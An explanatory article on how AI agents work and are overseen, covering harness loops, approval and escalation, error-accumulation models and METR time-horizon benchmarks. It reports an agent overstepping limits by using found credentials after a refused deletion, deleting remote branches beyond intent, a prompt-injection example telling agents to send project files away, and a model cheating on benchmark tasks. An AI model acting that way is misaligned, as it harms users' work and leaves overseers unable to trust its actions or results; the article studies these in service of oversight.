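# AI agents that act independently: what makes a model suitable for the work and how people oversee it

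## What an AI agent is and how people supervise one

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. A chatbot answers a question with text and then waits, while an agent built on the same model can search files, run programs, read the results and take many more steps before a person hears from it. Specialists have not agreed on a definition, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal that the user sets.

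Human oversight means people monitoring, checking, interrupting or overriding an automated system. With agents, the overseer is often not a specialist. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the person who hands over a task is also the one the agent asks for approval along the way.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Some of that text takes the form of tool calls, each a request to run a command, read a file, open a page or use another service. The harness, the software around the model, executes the request and returns the result to the model, as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains. The harness also manages what the model can see and enforces permissions. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing the harness without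 changing the model.

A small task shows the parts at work. A programmer types "clean up old branches" into a coding agent. A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, the store that holds a project's files and their history. Local branches sit on the programmer's own computer, and remote branches sit on a server that the whole team uses. The request comes from a real case in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the company's coding agent, and the loop runs roughly like this:

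1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model can see at that step. It holds standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, a note on permissions, the folder in which the agent is working, and the programmer's four words.
2. The model reads the context and produces either a message for the programmer or a tool call. Here it produces a command that lists the branches.
3. The harness checks the call against its permission rules. It can run the command, refuse it, or show a permission prompt, a request that a person approve one action before it runs. Listing branches changes nothing, so a harness will usually let it through.
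4. The result goes into the context: say, forty branch names with dates. A refusal goes in as a result too, and the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.
5. The model reads the longer context and produces the next call, perhaps a deletion. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it. That message may report success, or it may put a question to the programmer.

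*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic documents nearly the same one for developers who build agents on its Claude models. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the reply, which could include hundreds of tool calls, while Anthropic's developer documentation counts each pass through the loop as a turn. Anyone comparing turn counts across companies has to check which definition each company uses.

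The context grows with each pass, and every model has a limit on how much text it can process at once. When the context nears that limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns developers that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost when this happens. If the programmer had added "leave the release branches alone" at the start of a long session, that instruction could be gone by the time the agent deletes anything. The company advises keeping lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads with every request.

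A person is left to inspect the trace, which is the record of the agent's steps, its tool calls and the reasons it stated for them.

### How the small task goes wrong

The request "Clean up old branches" is ambiguous. "Old" could mean untouched for three months or already merged into the main code, and "branches" could mean the ones on the programmer's laptop or the ones on the team's server. In Anthropic's case, the agent listed the remote branches, selected some by a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones. An agent that misreads a request can destroy somebody's work even if it carries out every later step correctly.

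An agent can also understand the request correctly but be wrong about the facts. For example, it might intend to delete only the programmer's own branches but mistake a colleague's branch for one of them because the names look alike. Anthropic classifies this as an honest mistake about the "blast radius", meaning how far the damage from an action reaches.

An overeager action is meant to serve the user's goal but exceeds what the user authorized. For example, if a server refuses a deletion, the agent might use login details it happened to find elsewhere instead of stopping. Anthropic considers this behaviour hard to catch because the trace shows what looks like sensible problem-solving, with no hostile reasoning. The company treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

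In prompt injection, an attacker tries to divert an agent from the user's task by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. For example, an outsider could write a note on one of the branches telling any agent that reads it to send the project's files to another address. The note would enter the same context as the programmer's request. Codex labels instructions in the context with roles, so that a developer's instruction outranks a user's, but such labels help only if the model follows them.

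Anthropic also lists a misaligned model pursuing its own goal as a cause. When it described the feature, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

Someone who sees only the delete command cannot tell which of these causes produced it. A clearer request would prevent the misreading but would not help against the injected note. Blocking the command works in every case, which is why Anthropic designed its defence to stop the action regardless of the motive.

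### Seven points of supervision

People can begin supervising an agent before it acts by setting limits. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions make possible, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach the goal. The programmer could shrink the action-space by giving the agent an account that can read the team's server but cannot delete from it. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach, does something similar on a larger scale. A developer can also cap the number of passes through the loop or the money spent. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers limits that software enforces over written instructions for the model. But the supervisor has to choose tools and rules before seeing the situations in which they will apply. For example, a rule that permits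 all version-control commands looks harmless but allows deletion as well as listing. A sandbox may also not cover every tool the agent uses. According to Bolin, the one in Codex applies to Codex's own command-line tool but not to tools that the user connects from outside.

Next, if the agent offers a plan, the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The supervisor can see the intended steps in order and correct a misreading before the agent acts on it, often with a note as short as "local branches only". IMDA suggests that editing a plan may be more productive than simply approving or rejecting it. However, a plan can't account for what the agent has yet to find out. "Delete branches with no activity for 90 days" seems reasonable until one of those branches turns out to hold a colleague's unfinished work. Approval also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the plan.

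A permission prompt shows a person the actual command at the last moment when they can still prevent it. IMDA advises keeping these prompts short and making the risk clear, and it describes how Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language. But a prompt that displays a deletion pattern does not show who owns the forty branches or how the agent arrived at the pattern. People who must approve many prompts also become less attentive, which is called approval fatigue. One response is an automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. The reviewer's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through.

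A person can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting it, instead of approving each step. Anthropic gives developers a way to stop an agent while it is running. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) describes this kind of supervision in customer service at the software company Salesforce, where supervisors read live transcripts of an agent's conversations and transfer a customer to a human colleague when they judge it necessary. Someone watching sees much more than someone approving steps, including the order of events and the agent's stated reasons, though IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. However, an agent can act too quickly for a person to intervene. A command that deletes forty branches may finish before anyone has read it, and interrupting the agent then prevents only the next step.

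An agent or its harness may also stop and hand a decision to a person, which is called escalation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things to consider when deciding whether to escalate: whether the action is reversible, whether it affects other people or outside systems, how confident the agent is about what the user meant, how much the action costs, and whether the agent has done anything like it before in this setting. Developers can write cost and reversibility into the harness as fixed rules. Confidence is harder to write as a rule because it depends on the model's estimate of itself. The person sees only the questions the agent asks, as the agent frames them. For example, an agent that is certain "branches" means remote branches will not ask which branches the user meant. If nobody is there to answer, IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action by default.

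When the agent has finished, the supervisor can read its final message and inspect the changed repository. The message "Removed 14 old branches" can be true but omit that three of them belonged to someone else. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that verification must compare the actual state with the goal and the rules, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is not enough. For the branches, that means comparing a list made before the work with one made after it. But checking the repository will miss effects outside it, such as an email the agent sent.

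Undoing an agent's action is the last resort, and its usefulness depends almost entirely on the kind of action. Version control keeps earlier versions of files, so a bad edit is easy to find and reverse. Anthropic treats deleting remote branches as irreversible, though a colleague who still has a copy may be able to restore a branch once somebody notices it is gone. That colleague is the person most likely to notice, but they gave the agent no task and saw none of the earlier stages.

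### In the loop and on the loop

Writing about oversight often refers to a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) defines both terms, along with "out of the loop". With a human in the loop, the agent needs approval before every consequential action. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval, while a person follows its work through alerts or a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong. With the human out of the loop, the agent works by itself and receives only occasional guidance.

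*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines "on the loop" more strictly. A person is on the loop if the process always reaches a decision when nobody outside it intervenes, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override that decision or the process itself. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* adds that the person intervenes on their own judgment, not at the system's request.

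A programmer is in the loop if the agent would wait for approval to delete the branches while the programmer was at lunch, and on the loop if it would go ahead without it. Both can happen in one session, since a harness may let the agent read files freely but hold every deletion for approval. IMDA's four levels of human involvement range from approving every action, through approving significant steps and approving only critical ones, to merely observing. An automated reviewer moves the programmer from in the loop to on it for every action the reviewer decides.

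The terms for human supervision are older than language-model agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where a person must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person must authorize consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses serve as training material. An expert group used "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command" in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). All these terms describe a person's position in a process. A person who clicks "approve" without reading is in the loop by the plain definition, so we can tell very little from the label alone about how much protection the person provides.

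### What the work requires of the model

Because each point of supervision misses something, a lot depends on the model. It has to be able to finish long tasks. This ability is usually measured by the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50 per cent, based on how long they take a skilled human. Zhu and Cai warn against treating the time horizon as how long an agent can safely run unattended, because the human hours measure a task's complexity and many uses require a success rate far above 50 per cent.

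An agent has to finish tasks consistently. If it tidies a repository correctly on Monday but deletes the wrong branches when given the same request on Tuesday, it is hard to delegate to, even if its average performance looks good. It should also avoid unnecessary tool calls, because each one takes time, costs money, fills the context and lengthens the trace that a person may later have to read.

The other requirements concern how the agent works with the person who gave it the task. The model must follow its instructions and stay within limits that the user would obviously want but did not state. It must ask what "branches" means rather than guess, but not stop to confirm each of the forty names. It must report truthfully what it did, what it failed to do and what it left unchecked, because people often read only the final message. A model can be strong on some of these requirements and weak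 on others. If a ranking scored only completion, an agent that completed every task by ignoring its limits would come first.

### Kinds of evidence

An agent's test results depend on more than its model. Zhu and Cai define the system under test as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which the agent acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. Changing the commands that the harness offers can change a score even when the model stays the same. Each method of studying agents holds some of these four parts fixed and leaves others out.

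| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | What follows from stated assumptions, for instance about how errors accumulate | Whether real agents and real supervisors fit the assumptions |
| Benchmarks and behavioural tests | How a particular model and harness perform on set tasks under known conditions | Live accounts, changing software, problems that emerge over months |
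| Experiments on tools and training | Whether one change to the harness or the model makes a difference | Whether the difference carries over to other models and tasks |
| Experiments with people | How a design affects what supervisors notice and decide | Habits that form over months, and the pressure of real stakes |
| Usage data | What agents and their users do in real work | Their reasons, and harm that nobody recorded |
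| Incident reports | That a failure can happen, and often in what order events ran | How frequent it is, since few people count the uneventful runs |
| Surveys and rules | What people say they do, and what an authority expects of them | What they do in fact |

A company's account of its own product is good evidence that a feature exists and of how its designers meant it to work. It is weaker evidence of how well the feature performs because, as Zhu and Cai point out, such accounts typically lack independent replication and a full count of the cases from which the company drew the ones it reports. Much of the research on agents consists of preprints, which are released before peer review. Scores also go out of date quickly, because each applies to one version of a model in one harness, and developers keep changing both.

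## Theory of accumulating errors and of when to ask a person

An agent takes many steps to complete a task, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. Elementary probability shows how fast small error rates add up over a long task, and when it is worth stopping the agent to ask a person.

### From single steps to whole tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, its mistakes are independent of one another, and nobody corrects them. The agent completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time.

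Solving p^n = s for n gives n = ln(s) / ln(p), the number of steps an agent with accuracy p per step can complete at a chosen success rate s. For a 50 per cent success rate, this is about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and about 693 at 99.9 per cent. For an 80 per cent success rate, the figures drop to 22 and 223. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of single steps can hide progress, because going from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy adds less than one point to a single-step score but makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

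If the agent notices and fixes a share d of its mistakes before they do damage, its success rate rises to [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]^n. An agent that is 99 per cent accurate at each step and fixes half of its mistakes completes 100 steps about 61 per cent of the time. If it fixes nine in ten, it completes them about 90 per cent of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and fixes none. The formula overestimates success, though, because it assumes that repair takes no extra work and is always possible, and some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting a colleague's only copy of a file.

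It is less clear how well agents correct their mistakes. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while older ones tended to repeat failed actions. But *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere.

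The harness can help an agent recover from early errors. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, point out that an early error spreads through both the environment and the agent's context, so correcting a file still leaves the error in the context. Their system saves matching checkpoints of both, and an agent that gets into trouble can return to an earlier state with information from the failed attempt. The system raised success rates over the methods they compared it with. It can only rewind an environment that it controls, so it could not undo the sending of an email.

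### A half-life for agents

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord therefore replaced the number of steps with the time a skilled person would need for the task. He assumed a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute of such work, given no failure so far, is always the same. The success rate on a task of length t is then

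S(t) = 2^(−t / T50)

where T50 is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and T50 corresponds to their half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why being able to do a day's work doesn't amount to being able to do two.

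Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = T50 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), so the 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about one seventieth of the 50 per cent horizon. Ord checked the 80 per cent prediction against METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts 19 minutes and METR measured 15. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

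The constant-hazard prediction fits Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, much worse. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a result that users of the forum LessWrong discussed under the title *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. A constant hazard then implies an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. Uncertainty about the 50 per cent horizon doesn't obviously explain the gap, because even the lower end of METR's 95 per cent interval, 1 hour 49 minutes, implies 35 minutes. However, the 27-minute estimate is also uncertain.

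Opus 4.5 is an extreme case of a wider pattern. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that 80 per cent horizons are four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

### Why the prediction fails

One explanation is that the hazard falls as the agent progresses through a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, κ. The hazard falls over time if κ is below 1, stays constant if it is 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model he tested, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. Perhaps an agent that gets through the start of a task has understood it, and so is less likely to fail later. Because of this result, Ord withdrew his assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline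 as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

A κ of 0.6 lowers the prediction for Opus 4.5 from 93 minutes to about 44, which is still longer than METR's figure. Matching both of METR's figures would require a κ of about 0.48. For this reason, Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low κ, and he was puzzled when its fitted value was similar to other models'.

But the same curve can arise without any falling hazard, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Imagine that an agent practically never fails half of the tasks at any length, and has a constant hazard with a half-life of 37 minutes on the other half. It would complete 80 per cent of all 27-minute tasks and 50 per cent of those lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, exactly METR's two figures for Opus 4.5. The hazard never changes within any task. The long tasks that the agent completes are simply the ones it was always going to complete.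 Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. (The made-up mixture can't be right in detail, since the success rate would never fall below 50 per cent however long the task.)

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length like the strength of a chess opponent, instead of assuming that an agent risks failing at each moment. In the simplest form of this model, an agent of strength a completes a task of length t with probability a / (a + t), so the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. The predicted 80 per cent horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 15 minutes, which matches METR's measurement, but the prediction of 72 minutes for Opus 4.5 does not.

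*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a success curve of METR's type can't show whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises within each task if the 80 per cent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. Opus 4.5 meets this condition, with a ratio of less than a tenth.

Running the same task twice helps show how the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a 30-minute task carry the same total risk as one run of an hour-long task, so both short runs should succeed about as often as the long one does. If the hazard rises within a task, both short runs should succeed more often than the long one, because they avoid its riskier later part. Among leading models in METR's original data, Zhao's median estimate implies that two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed about as often as one run of a 39-minute task. For all five of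 those models, including Opus 4.5, the results are evidence against a hazard that falls or stays level, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord concluded.

This holds only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data, for instance that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. In METR's newer data, the result also depends on how METR obtained the human times. Even if the estimate is right, it could also mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs for it. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

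Part of the gap for Opus 4.5 may also be due to chance in the selection of tasks. One LessWrong commenter noted that the model completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, most of them in cybersecurity, but about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours. Results like these flatten a curve that has to slope steadily downwards, and a flatter curve moves the two horizons further apart. METR's newer, larger set still has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

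The disagreement over which curve to use matters most to people who need high reliability. Opus 4.5's 99 per cent horizon is about four minutes if the hazard is constant, but about 15 seconds under a Weibull curve with κ at 0.6. Hamilton's Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve does, but the two give very different horizons at such high success rates. Ord concludes that 99 per cent horizons are deeply uncertain. A supervisor can't safely work one out from a published 50 per cent figure.

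### How earlier mistakes affect later steps

Sinha and colleagues studied errors step by step in a task that required no planning. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

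Accuracy on individual turns also declined, so p was not constant. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the context does some harm. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. Because the researchers planted those errors, this is good evidence that a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

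Larger models handled long contexts better, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem. The thinking versions of Qwen3 stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. Removing old history also helped, while telling a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

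The study's task, adding numbers, is far simpler than tidying a repository, and its measure of success counts any mistake as a failure even if the model later corrects it. However, Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop online. They tested models from 2025 and expect that training for a particular task could change the results.

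Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, followed up with a 400-step task and scored its parts separately. A small non-thinking Qwen3 model processed one record at a time, kept count and had to recognise any record it had already seen. Across 20 runs, the count was right in all 8,000 steps, but errors in recognising repeats rose from about 2 per 1,000 steps in the first half to 11 per 1,000 in the second, a difference that a single error rate would have hidden.

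Serval then changed the count in the model's history by ten. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When an exact reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to the right number within one or two steps, again in all 20 runs. Similarly, an agent that miscounts the branches it has deleted might do better if the harness keeps a separate list of them and shows it to the agent at every step.

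However, adding text does not always help, even when the text is relevant. A block of irrelevant material before each step made the count fail in every run. In every run where Serval tried repeating the task's rules before each step, errors in recognising repeats appeared within 25 steps. These results come from one small model, and the reminders were always correct, which may not be true in a real harness.

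### When to ask

If errors accumulate and agents miss some of their own, a person has to catch some of the rest. But each question interrupts somebody. Suppose an action has a chance q of being harmful and would cause a loss L if it were. A reviewer stops a share r of harmful actions, and each interruption costs c. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is q × L. If it asks, the cost is c plus the harm that the reviewer misses, (1 − r) × q × L. Asking is cheaper when

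r × q × L > c

Suppose an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying 1,000 minutes of work, and asking a person first takes half a minute. The expected loss without asking is one minute. A reviewer who stops 90 per cent of harmful actions saves 0.9 minutes on average, so asking saves more time than it takes. If the reviewer stops only 13.6 per cent, the catch rate in an experiment that a later section covers, asking saves 0.136 minutes, less than the half minute it takes. Asking breaks even when the reviewer stops half of harmful actions (r = 0.5).

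A less attentive reviewer should therefore get fewer questions, and only about riskier actions. With the same L and c, asking the 90 per cent reviewer is worthwhile for any action with more than a 0.06 per cent chance of harm. For the 13.6 per cent reviewer, the threshold is about 0.37 per cent.

The rule ignores the possibility that a reviewer may refuse harmless actions, which makes asking less worthwhile. It also requires the agent or harness to estimate q, and an agent that has misread the request will estimate it badly. The five considerations in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* help to estimate L (through reversibility, for instance) and q (through the agent's confidence about what the user meant), but none concerns r. An agent that followed only these considerations would therefore ask the same questions whether the reviewer was fresh or exhausted.

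### When the reviewer tires

The reviewer's catch rate also depends on how many questions the agent asks. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assumes that each escalation uses some of the reviewer's limited attention. In Turan's model, a reviewer catches every harmful action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, the catch rate r falls by 0.02 with each additional review, to a minimum of 0.2.

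With a capacity of 25 and the figures from the example, r reaches the break-even value of 0.5 at the fiftieth prompt, and the next prompt would take more time than it is expected to save. The harness should stop asking sooner than that, because each prompt also makes the reviewer less reliable on every later one. If 20 similar prompts are still to come, an extra prompt past the capacity adds 0.02 minutes to each of them, or 0.4 minutes in total, which raises the time attributable to the extra prompt from 0.5 to 0.9 minutes. The harness should therefore save its questions for the actions with the highest q × L, even if asking about a minor action would be worthwhile on its own.

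An automated scorer first rated the risk of 125 coding-agent actions, a set deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Turan then ran the model on them. The table shows the share of actions the scorer should pass to the reviewer to let the least danger through, and how the result compares with passing on every action.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
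|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, more oversight makes the system less safe beyond a certain point. Turan states that this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and no people took part in the study. The exact percentages mean little outside this set of actions. To be useful in practice, the model needs a measured curve for r, and Turan proposes a study with human reviewers to find one.

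The simulation also shows a problem with r. Counting the harmful actions a reviewer stops requires agreement on which actions are harmful. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as three different reviewers would. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers may differ more or less than that, but a single value of r has no clear meaning for actions that reviewers disagree about.

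### The irony of automation

Automation may also cause reviewers to lose the skill to judge the work, which they cannot regain overnight the way they can recover from tiredness. Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

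In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that supervising an agent requires knowledge of the work, critical judgement and a grasp of the current situation. In their view, people keep these abilities by doing the work themselves, so those who hand it to an agent get less practice, and newcomers may never acquire the skills. Supervisors then rely on shortcuts, and the paper cites research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

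Under the rule for when to ask, better agents could make this worse. As an agent improves, q falls and fewer actions are worth a question. The person then sees fewer cases and gets less practice, which lowers r and makes even fewer questions worthwhile. Each decision to stop asking can be sensible at the time, but together they can leave nobody able to deal with the rare serious failure.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn, without showing that it has happened, that people's approvals could change how agents behave. Developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken supervision further.

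The paper's remedies include regular work without the agent, breaks, rotation between tasks, and asking people to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. The paper also proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the supervisor catches, which would give an organisation a direct estimate of r. It acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees.

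The paper answers three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did with search engines. Its reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while a plan is under way, and that capabilities are advancing too quickly for people to catch up. That difference is real, but the evidence for lasting harm is weaker, consisting largely of studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and people's own accounts of losing attention. Neither measures how well someone supervises an agent after a year of doing it.

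Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper partly accepts this, and several of its proposals are tools. But people rarely study explanations, and an explanation can be wrong or make a reader settle on an opinion too early. No interface will help someone who has spent too many hours approving actions or who doesn't know the subject.

The last objection is that well-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary, because q in the rule would become so small that asking would never be worthwhile. At a 0.01 per cent chance of harm, even a perfect reviewer in the earlier example would save only 0.1 minutes per question, while the interruption takes 0.5. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on people's preferences is a poor way to achieve it if those people prefer fluent, agreeable answers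 to ones that invite scrutiny. People who trust an agent more are also likely to give it access to more valuable things, which would increase L. If L grows as fast as q shrinks, a question is worth as much as it was before.

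## Benchmarks of long tasks and reliability

Benchmarks measure an agent's success rate on a fixed set of tasks. Probability theory can then turn that rate into a forecast. For long tasks, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR takes its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the agent has succeeded. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled people to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If three people succeed in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, the task counts as a 3-hour task, because 3 is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 4.5. For some tasks METR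 has no reliable times, so it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which predicts the agent's success rate on a task of length t:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

T50 is again the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = T50 × 4^(−1/β). The 80 per cent horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon if β is 1, as in the simplest Bradley–Terry model, but about a tenth of it if β is 0.6.

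A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so their running time is shorter. The people METR times have never seen the project before, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, so the horizon doesn't represent two hours of an experienced employee's work.

METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than one long task. Similarly, if an agent could judge each branch separately, tidying 4,000 branches would not be a longer task in this sense than tidying 40. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

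### Results near the limit of the tests

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It estimated the model's 50 per cent horizon at "at least 16 hours" and its 80 per cent horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The 80 per cent horizon is thus at most a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon, but it would be about a third if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task. Someone who needs an agent to succeed four times in five can expect this only on tasks of up to about three hours, and only if the work resembles METR's tasks.

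METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, but it has few that are hard enough for the strongest models. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

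The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out three months before METR added Mythos Preview. METR estimated the model's 50 per cent horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, although she works at METR and considers its software benchmarks among the best.

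Horizons also change when the tasks do. With the larger set, the estimate for GPT-5, an OpenAI model, rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the estimate for one version of the older GPT-4 fell by more than half. The models were the same as before. Together such changes made progress since 2023 look faster, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. (It made this comparison before March 2026, when it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.)

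Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length grows from 2 to 30 minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rises steadily again. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted results held back from the fitting better.

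METR has since changed the tests again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new results on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, the update includes much longer tasks than the original set, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

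### How cheating changes the result

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's horizon depended mostly on what METR did with those attempts:

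| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The first row, which counts cheating as failure, is the most useful for someone deciding whether to delegate work, because a user who receives a cheated result still doesn't have what they asked for. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

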